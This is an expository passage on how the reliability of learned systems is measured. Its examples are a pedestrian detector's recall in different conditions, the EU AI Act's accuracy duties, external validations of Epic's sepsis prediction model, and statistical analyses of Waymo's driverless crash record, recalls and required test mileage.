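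They tested the idea on an object detector and 10,000 labelled images from a public collection of driving scenes. The measure was recall, the share of the people in the images whom the detector found:

| Situation | People in the images | People found | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% |
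| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% |

The detector found 23% of the people in fog, but the estimate is 25% because the method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each situation:

estimated recall = (people found + 1) / (people present + 2)

Littlewood and Strigini used the same rule for the past successes of a development method. The rule keeps an estimate from going to an extreme when there is little data. For example, the detector missed the only truck in fog at night, but its estimated chance of detecting a truck in those conditions is one-third instead of zero.

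A standard 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 22 is about 8% to 45%. The low recall in fog is therefore unlikely to be due to chance if the 22 cases are independent. They may not be independent, because several people can appear in the same image.

Herd and colleagues also combine the situations into one overall figure, weighted by how often each occurs. The estimate is again 65.3%, because the weights come from the same images, but the uncertainty is larger. They express uncertainty as 2/(n + 2) for n observations. Their combined value is 0.00174, about 21 times the value for the pooled data. About 1,150 observations would give the same value, although the data contain 24,650. Pooling gives too much confidence because it treats every image as equally informative about every situation.

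A user with different conditions can change the weights. If half of the people a fleet encounters appear in fog at dawn or dusk and half in clear daylight, the expected recall would be 45%. That figure is rough because it depends on those 22 cases, but the developer can use it to decide where to collect more data. Herd and colleagues suggest restricting use in such conditions or testing more there first.

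The method depends on identifying the conditions correctly. When the estimated probability of rain is 80%, the program assigns 0.8 of each observation to rain and 0.2 to dry weather. In one experiment, Herd and colleagues deliberately counted some clear-day observations as fog. Even a small number noticeably raised the estimated recall in fog, because there were so few real fog observations to outweigh them. Mislabelled weather would therefore inflate the detector's estimated performance most in the conditions with the least data.

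The number of named situations also grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with two values each make 1,024 situations, which would leave an average of 24 people in each. Herd and colleagues concede this, and also that a fixed error rate per situation ignores differences within it, such as dark clothing at night. The estimate counts a missed pedestrian close to the car the same as one far away, and it leaves out any situation that nobody thought to list.

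For an underwater vehicle, the choice between these methods depends mainly on what labelled data exist. If people have labelled many images from real missions, grouping them by depth, water clarity and lighting is simple and requires no guesses about the correct answers. Small cells are better at finding errors between the labelled images, but only where at least one labelled image is nearby. Shadow mode also needs labels, because a recorded answer can't be used to measure errors until someone finds out whether it was right.

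### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how its accuracy was measured. Robustness includes resistance to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. The cybersecurity provisions list adversarial examples among the attacks to guard against.

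The Act sets no general failure probability. Levy and Perl point out that Article 9 (on risk management) and Article 15 require documentation but do not specify the form of the evidence. A provider could submit a cell-based estimate, a RoMA certificate or a table of recall by situation. It could also submit a single average, such as 65% for the driving detector, which would not show the buyer how well the detector works in fog.

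Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the details, and a system that conforms to them is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. One standard, on quality management, was published that month, and the rest were still in development.

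In 2026, partly because of this delay, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Whether an underwater vehicle's classifier is high-risk depends on the vehicle's use and on whether the classifier is a safety component of such a product. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the amendments more cosmetic than real and argues that they mainly bought the EU time.

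## A hospital's sepsis alert: the vendor's accuracy and the users' tests

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague, so many hospitals use software to estimate which patients are at risk. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, whose medical-records software has about 41% of the US inpatient market. Hospitals can check such a program more easily than the operators of an underwater vehicle can check an image classifier, because hospital records later show which patients had sepsis. But many hospitals began using the model with only Epic's own accuracy figure.

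### From a patient's record to an alert

Epic released version 1 in 2018. It had developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters, meaning hospital stays or visits, according to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of items in the patient's record into a risk:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

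Each x is an item such as a vital sign or a drug order, and each b is a weight that Epic fitted to past patients. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chose. Anyone with access to the formula can read every weight, but they can't tell from the weights alone how many cases the model will miss, because that also depends on the patients.

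Epic's information sheet reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, based on data from three sites. The curve plots the share of cases the model catches against the share of patients without the condition it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) explains the area as the chance that the model ranks a patient with the condition above one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

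Suppose two patients with sepsis have scores of 9 and 4, and three without it have scores of 7, 3 and 1. There are six ways to pair a patient who has sepsis with one who does not. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUC does not depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing models. But the number of cases the alert catches and the number of alerts nurses receive do depend on the threshold, so a hospital cannot work them out from the AUC.

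### The Michigan test of 2021

Researchers at the University of Michigan compared version 1's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The AUC was 0.63, well below Epic's range. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, a threshold that Epic recommended as one option. Per 1,000 stays, the results were:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
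|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

The model detected 22 of the 66 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. If each patient with sepsis is a demand, its probability of failure on demand was 0.67, whereas even SIL 1 allows no more than 0.1. Only 22 of the 181 alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Nurses and doctors who receive many false alerts may start to ignore every alert.

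The number of alerts per true case also depends on how common sepsis is. If only 30 patients in 1,000 had it, the same detection and false-alert rates would produce about 10 true alerts and 165 false ones. Staff would have to examine about 18 patients to find one case.

### Why Epic's figure was higher

Part of the difference came from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of Medicare and the US public health agency, and excluded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened.

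A later Michigan study of about 77,000 adults shows how much timing matters. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives the results for version 1:

| Scores included | Chance of ranking a patient with sepsis higher |
|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 87% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Before anyone ordered a blood culture | 53% |

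The model and the hospital are the same in all three rows. Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they already suspect sepsis. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so it could give a patient a high score because a doctor had already recognised the problem. Such a score helps to identify sepsis but comes too late to warn the doctor.

Patients also differed between hospitals. Patel and colleagues list AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for nine hospitals in one network. The two lowest values came from the hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of encounters, and the two highest from hospitals with less than 5%. Pooling these results with the two Michigan studies gave an average of 0.65, which is of limited use to any one hospital when the values vary this much. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found that version 1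 also performed poorly in two county emergency departments.

Epic replied in 2021 that the Michigan team had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid-response team that wants to assess many patients. According to Jercich, Epic said that doctors and ward nurses would need a higher threshold to reduce false alerts, and that hospitals should tune the model before using it. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

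The objection to the threshold is fair as regards the number of alerts, but a higher threshold would have made the model miss more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed. The choice of threshold also does not explain the low AUC, which covers all thresholds. The 183 patients are a real benefit, but they made up only one in 38 of the patients who set off an alert at that threshold. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and said the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. The main criticism still holds, because hospitals wanted to know how well the model warned of sepsis before doctors suspected it, and Epic's figure measured something else.

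### Version 2

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It adds up the results of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Epic trained it on a clinical definition called Sepsis-3, which requires signs of organ damage and a suspected infection. Hospitals can retrain the model on their own patients, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

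Those counts come from Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had retrained it. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. To compare the systems, they set each one's threshold to catch 60% of cases:

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Threshold score | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
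|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

At Michigan, staff would still have to examine about eight patients for each true case, as in 2021, but would find 60% of cases instead of 33%. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught far fewer. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan this excluded 30% of sepsis cases from the test. Counting them as missed would reduce the sensitivity to

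0.60 × 0.70 = 42%

although nobody could have given much warning of sepsis that was present almost on arrival.

Version 2 was better than version 1 at every site, but version 1 had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 on these same patients, so part of the improvement since 2021 comes from a different mix of patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show how large this effect can be. They tested a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, where 68% of patients went home from the emergency department. The AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. A patient with a sprained ankle is easy to rank below one with sepsis, so a hospital that includes many such patients in its test gets a higher AUC.

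The AUC also still depends on the definition of sepsis, even when it is calculated from the same scores. Under Sepsis-3, 5,832 of the Mass General Brigham encounters counted as cases. Under a definition used for hospital quality reporting, 2,366 did, and the AUC rose to 0.94. Under one designed for public health surveillance, the AUC fell to 0.85.

Version 2 depends less on what doctors already suspect. Wong and colleagues repeated their test using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or lactate (a blood test that helps to detect sepsis), and the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. In the cases version 2 caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order. Dutta and colleagues also found no loss of accuracy for Sepsis-3 before blood cultures or antibiotics, but the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 before the first lactate order. That drop is hard to reconcile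 with their conclusion that accuracy did not fall significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 without local retraining on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine. The AUC was 0.86, at the top of Epic's range, so the new model and its new training definition may have closed much of the gap between Epic's figure and the users' results. None of these studies compared the retrained and original models on the same patients, a comparison that would show how much retraining contributed.

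Tuttle and colleagues are more critical of how most studies calculate the AUC. The usual method gives each patient one score, the highest before sepsis or during the stay, but nurses see a series of alerts. At every hour of the stay, Tuttle and colleagues therefore took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, and false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24. When they simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later true ones.

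Their method is stricter than others because it averages separate results for each hour of the stay, so the model gained nothing from giving higher scores soon after admission, when most sepsis occurs. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions, but pooled them, and found an AUC of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Even so, staff at their four sites would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts for each true one.

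### Clearance and recalls

US law generally treats software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, but since 2016 it has excluded some programs that advise clinicians. One condition for exclusion is that clinicians can review the basis for the advice themselves instead of relying on the program. A score that combines dozens of inputs does not easily meet this condition. None of the conditions sets a minimum accuracy, so a hospital cannot assume the FDA has checked the accuracy of every program it buys.

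Most AI-enabled devices that need permission get it through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Clearance does not require prospective testing on people, as Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) note in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. The manufacturer of a new kind of device can use the De Novo route, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

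Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI-enabled device the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They found registered trials for only 34 of the 1,357 devices, and only three trials measured outcomes such as death or readmission. More devices have had some clinical testing. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found clinical performance studies for 505 of 903 devices authorised by August 2024, but a study of accuracy does not show whether patients do better.

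The FDA has authorised at least one sepsis tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* reports that its AUC was 0.81 in external validation. That is slightly below the range for Epic's version 2, but the patient groups differed too much to rank the two tools fairly.

Two studies have examined recalls. Lee and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices, some of them several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all 510(k) devices. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

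Ren and colleagues found that 43 of the 903 devices they studied had been recalled. The recall rate was 7.8% without a clinical performance study and 2.6% with one, but the difference was much smaller after they adjusted for other characteristics. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with widely overlapping uncertainty ranges. The type of product mattered more, as manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of standalone programs.

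The low rate for standalone programs does not show that they are more accurate. A recall happens only after someone notices a problem, and when software misses a case of sepsis, staff see no sign of the error, just as with a falsely normal oximeter reading. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls.

### How long a local figure lasts

A hospital can avoid relying on the vendor's figure by running the model in shadow mode, without alerts, and comparing its scores with later diagnoses. Mass General Brigham and Tufts did this. Each result applies only to the version of the model, the patients and the period tested.

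The Michigan test shows how quickly the period can end. Its records stop in October 2019, so the results published in 2021 described patients from before the pandemic. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first covid-19 admission, the university paused the alerts because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests distribution shift as a possible cause, since the model had not been developed for patients with covid-19, but notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched. Dutta and colleagues, however, checked version 2 week by week for five and a half months in 2024 and found no decline.

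Once alerts are on, they can change which patients the test counts as having sepsis. Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected when doctors order a culture and give antibiotics. Suppose 100 patients set off alerts and 20 of them have sepsis. If the alerts lead doctors to order cultures and give antibiotics to five of the other 80, whose organ damage has another cause, those five will also count as sepsis cases. The share of alerts counted as correct rises from 20% to 25%, although the model is no better. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after version 2 was introduced, which makes a large new effect unlikely. But all four health systems had already been using alerts from version 1, so the earlier rates may have included the same effect.

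Small hospitals have a further problem because they see few cases. Two small hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months. If a model catches 60% of 102 cases, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 102) ≈ 9.5 percentage points

Reducing the margin to three points would take about 1,000 cases, or four and a half years of records from both hospitals, but Epic replaced version 1 after four years.

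## Driverless taxis: counting miles on public roads

A driverless taxi senses the road with cameras, radar and lidar, which sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Learned components turn the signals into a list of objects and predict how each will move. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Few learned systems have a service record this long, and even fewer have an operator that publishes how much the system was used as well as its failures.

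### Sensors that work and still miss

An FMEA of a lidar would list a dead laser or a jammed motor. But a working lidar can still miss an object whose surface reflects too little light, and a low sun can blind a working camera. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) groups such events as perception errors. A sensor may miss an object, report one that isn't there, badly misjudge an object's position or speed, or mislabel it. The engineer has to decide which of these errors matter for safety, because that depends on what the car does with the data.

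Perception errors come in runs, like a network's errors on successive camera frames. A lidar might take 20 measurements a second, and a single bad one seldom matters, since the software waits for several that agree. Berk and colleagues therefore count runs of at least j errors in a row:

λ_j = λ_(j−1) × P(another error, given j − 1 errors in a row)

Suppose there are 72,000 measurements an hour, and errors begin in ten of them. If successive measurements were independent, two errors in a row would occur about once in 720 hours. If each error has an even chance of continuing into the next measurement, two in a row occur five times an hour.

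Weather changes the error rate over longer periods. Berk and colleagues therefore divide the test time among weather conditions in proportion to how common each is, and use Bayesian statistics to calculate how long the test must be. To be 95% sure that a sensor makes no more than one safety-relevant error in ten million hours, an engineer needs 19.2 million hours of testing without an error. In a region with snow 5% of the time, 960,000 of those hours must be in snow.

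They prefer this method because engineers often misread the usual significance test. Suppose 100 sensors are submitted for testing and only 20 meet the target. If half of those 20 pass, and 5% of the other 80 pass by luck, ten good sensors and four bad ones are approved. So 29% of the approved sensors miss the target, although the test has a nominal error rate of 5%.

However, the zero-failure bound would require 30 million hours of testing, not 19.2 million. The difference comes from the engineer's prior belief about the error rate. Berk and colleagues use a standard prior for people with no information about the rate and call it conservative, but it favours low error rates enough to shorten the test by about a third.

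Using several sensors can shorten the test much more. Berk and colleagues consider three identical sensors with a majority vote. The system fails when at least two of them err in the same measurement. The target for the whole system is again one error in ten million hours. The correlation below is approximately the chance that one sensor errs when another does.

| Correlation between sensors | Error-free test of each sensor |
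|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 40 hours |
| 0.0001 | 5,900 hours |
| 1 (always err together) | 19.2 million hours |

The 5,900-hour test is enough only if the engineer already knows how correlated the sensors' errors are. Berk and colleagues expected that a larger test would be needed to show that the correlation is low. As with several versions of a program, showing directly that joint errors are rare enough takes 30 million hours, as long as testing the whole system. Combining sensor data by majority vote is also a simplification, and modern methods would probably do better.

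### How many miles without a death

A company can instead test the whole car and count crashes per mile. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far test cars would have to go. US traffic in 2013 killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. The zero-failure bound then requires

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death, at 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles from 2009 to 2015.

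The distance depends heavily on the claim and on how common the outcome is:

| Claim about the failure rate | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No higher than human drivers', after a test with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

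The last row also allows for bad luck, by including enough driving that a car that really is 20% better has an 80% chance of passing. For deaths, the fleet of 100 cars would need about 500 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving before selling the cars. That conclusion has held up, as Waymo collected nearly all of its driverless miles while running a taxi service.

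### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. The crash data come from reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, and include crashes that were another driver's fault. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences for the 271.3 million miles. The intervals do not include uncertainty in the human rate.

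| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

In the most recent peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, and found significantly lower rates for all three outcomes. The largest reduction was at intersections, where injury crashes between vehicles were 96% lower (interval 87% to 99%) and crashes with an airbag deployment were 91% lower (76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), an earlier comparison over 7.1 million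 miles found an 80% reduction in injury crashes. The estimate has barely changed since then, while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

Waymo's researchers produced these comparisons. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, separately studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its report *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The second figure was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but the sample was small.

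### The human baseline

A percentage reduction also depends on the human rate, which is harder to measure than Waymo's. People fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes, whereas a driverless taxi company risks penalties if it leaves one out of its reports. The IIHS researchers therefore read the companies' reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They kept only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. A stricter or looser judgement would change the 68%.

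Waymo deals with the same problem by raising the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. The 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, and the airbag figures don't include it.

Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The adjustment has a large effect in San Francisco, where the benchmark becomes 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. It is sensible because busy streets have more crashes, but it uses yearly traffic averages, so it cannot account for the time of day.

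Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Waymo says that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. As a rough check, if removing the worst drivers halved the human injury rate, Waymo's would still be 64% lower. Using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives a reduction in injury claims of 90% compared with recent models and 92% compared with all cars.

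The baseline would have to be wrong by a factor of more than four to cancel the difference in injuries. The data therefore support the claim that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the surface streets of these cities. They also support a lower rate of serious injury, though the size of that reduction depends on three crashes. The data include little or no driving in snow and do not cover other companies. Those companies do not publish their mileage, so researchers can compare their mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does, but not their crash rates.

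Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to support a claim about deaths. If there had been no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo's three most serious crashes may include deaths, which it does not list separately because it has too few miles for a significant result. A single death would raise the mileage needed to show a rate no higher than the human one from 275 million to about 435 million.

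Even so, the answer may be only a few years away. The 500-year figure assumed 100 cars and a 20% improvement. If Waymo's death rate is 80% below 1.09 per 100 million miles, 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of a statistically significant result. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and added about 100 million in the next six months. At that pace it would reach 580 million around the start of 2028.

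### Adding prior evidence conservatively

Before a car goes on the road, its developers have evidence from simulation, test tracks and earlier models. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence, but the result depends on the prior distribution, and engineers can rarely justify a complete one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires them to justify much less. Bishop, Littlewood, Povyakalo and others developed it for safety-critical software, and Zhao and others applied it to road tests of autonomous vehicles in 2019.

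In its simplest form, the engineer makes one statement: the probability is θ that the true failure rate is no higher than some low value ε. Many priors fit this statement. The method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car after a test without failures. It places the whole of θ at ε, and the rest just above the required rate p, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is

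θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

Take the human death rate as p, and suppose the engineer is 90% sure that the car is at least ten times safer. Then

n = ln(19 × 0.1/0.9) / (0.981 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 76 million miles

instead of 275 million. An engineer who is only 50% sure needs 300 million miles, more than with no prior at all, because the method assumes that the other half of the probability lies in the worst possible place. At 95%, the formula requires no miles. The road test has then become redundant, and everything depends on the evidence for θ.

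If the car fails during the test, the least favourable prior places the probability θ at a failure rate of exactly zero. The failure has ruled out that rate, so confidence in the car falls to zero. To avoid this, the engineer must also state a lowest believable failure rate above zero. That is easy to defend for a taxi, since other drivers will sometimes hit it whatever it does.

### Simulated crashes

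Simulation can supply some of the prior evidence. A simulator that reproduced ordinary traffic would spend most of its time on uneventful driving, so engineers use rare-event sampling to reach the dangerous cases sooner. One such method is multilevel splitting, which the Liverpool group used for image classifiers. Another is importance sampling, which makes dangerous events more common and then gives each a smaller weight.

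Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one encounter out of 10,000, and the engineer makes this happen in half of the simulated encounters. Each crash after a cut-in then counts as

0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002

of a crash. If 10,000 simulated encounters produce 100 such crashes, the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or two per million encounters. Ordinary sampling would need about 50 million encounters to produce as many crashes.

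This method saves computer time, but it relies on the figure of one in 10,000, which has to come from outside the simulation. If dangerous cut-ins are three times as common on real roads, the true crash rate from this cause is three times the estimate, and running more simulations will not reveal the mistake. Behaviour that the simulator cannot produce adds nothing to the estimate, however often it occurs in a real city.

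*TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 simulated drives with the route-planning part of Autoware, an open-source driving system. The planner crashed about once every 240 miles, some 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The simulator gave the planner the true position of every object and the true state of every traffic light, so the estimate excludes perception errors. The simulation alone also can't show whether the planner is that bad or the simulated traffic is harsher than real traffic.

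Waymo has simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. It reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but it is no evidence about crashes that only a computer would cause, because the sample contains none.

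### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself under the supervision of an operator. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had made of her. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, and the software took her for a vehicle. The lidar detections followed:

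| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

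The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it also stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept treating her as a new object even though she was walking steadily across the road.

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but then waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had added to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour. The operator had been looking at a phone. The NTSB gave this as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

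A car travelling at 44 miles per hour and braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 28 metres, a distance it would cover in 1.4 seconds without braking. The sensors had detected Herzberg four seconds before the car reached the last point at which it could have stopped in time. A row reading "pedestrian misclassified" in a failure table would not have shown that repeated changes of label would erase the record of her movement, or that a safeguard against false alarms would then use up most of the time left for braking. On most other nights, the same delay may well have been harmless or even useful.

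### Failures found in service

Waymo's recalls are mostly fleet-wide software updates, because every car runs the same program. In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 vehicles after some had hit gates, chains and similar barriers. In December 2025 it issued a recall because its taxis had driven past school buses stopped with red lights flashing and stop arms out.

In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 taxis because they could not recognise freeway construction zones and ramp closures, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). In November it filed two more recalls, one for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the entire fleet.

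California barred Waymo from its freeways days before the November recalls. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the state acted because three taxis had driven into construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. The state called the taxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane problem.

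When a taxi passes a school bus without hitting a child, the mile counts as safe in the crash statistics, so these failures could continue for a long time without affecting the rates in Waymo's comparison. The comparison also covers only surface streets, because Waymo has few freeway miles so far. City streets and freeways under repair belong to different operational profiles, so an engineer can learn little about how the taxis handle freeway repairs from 271 million miles driven mostly on city streets.

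The recalls show that a fleet can have a very good average safety record and still fail repeatedly in a situation that an engineer could easily describe. The reduction in injuries still holds. Human drivers also pass school buses and enter closed lanes, and nobody has published a rate for either human drivers or driverless taxis that would allow a comparison.

### Old miles and new software

Waymo adds up the miles from all its software releases. It explains that smaller samples would weaken the statistics, that most of the miles are recent, and that researchers have long pooled data this way in studies of automatic braking. It uses a separate approval process to decide whether each new release is safe enough.

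Pooled figures measure how much harm the service has prevented so far, but they are a poor guide to the program now on the road. Suppose an update tripled the injury-crash rate, from 0.67 to 2 per million miles. After ten million miles there would be 20 crashes instead of about seven, but the pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.72, while the change would be noticeable in the figures for the new release alone.

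Starting again from zero has its own cost. Human drivers have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, so a new release needs

3 / 0.21 ≈ 14 million miles

without one to show that it is no worse. Waymo drove about 3.9 million miles a week in the first half of 2026, which makes nearly four weeks. For deaths, the 275 million miles would take about 16 months. If updates come more often than that, no single release can ever have its own evidence about deaths.

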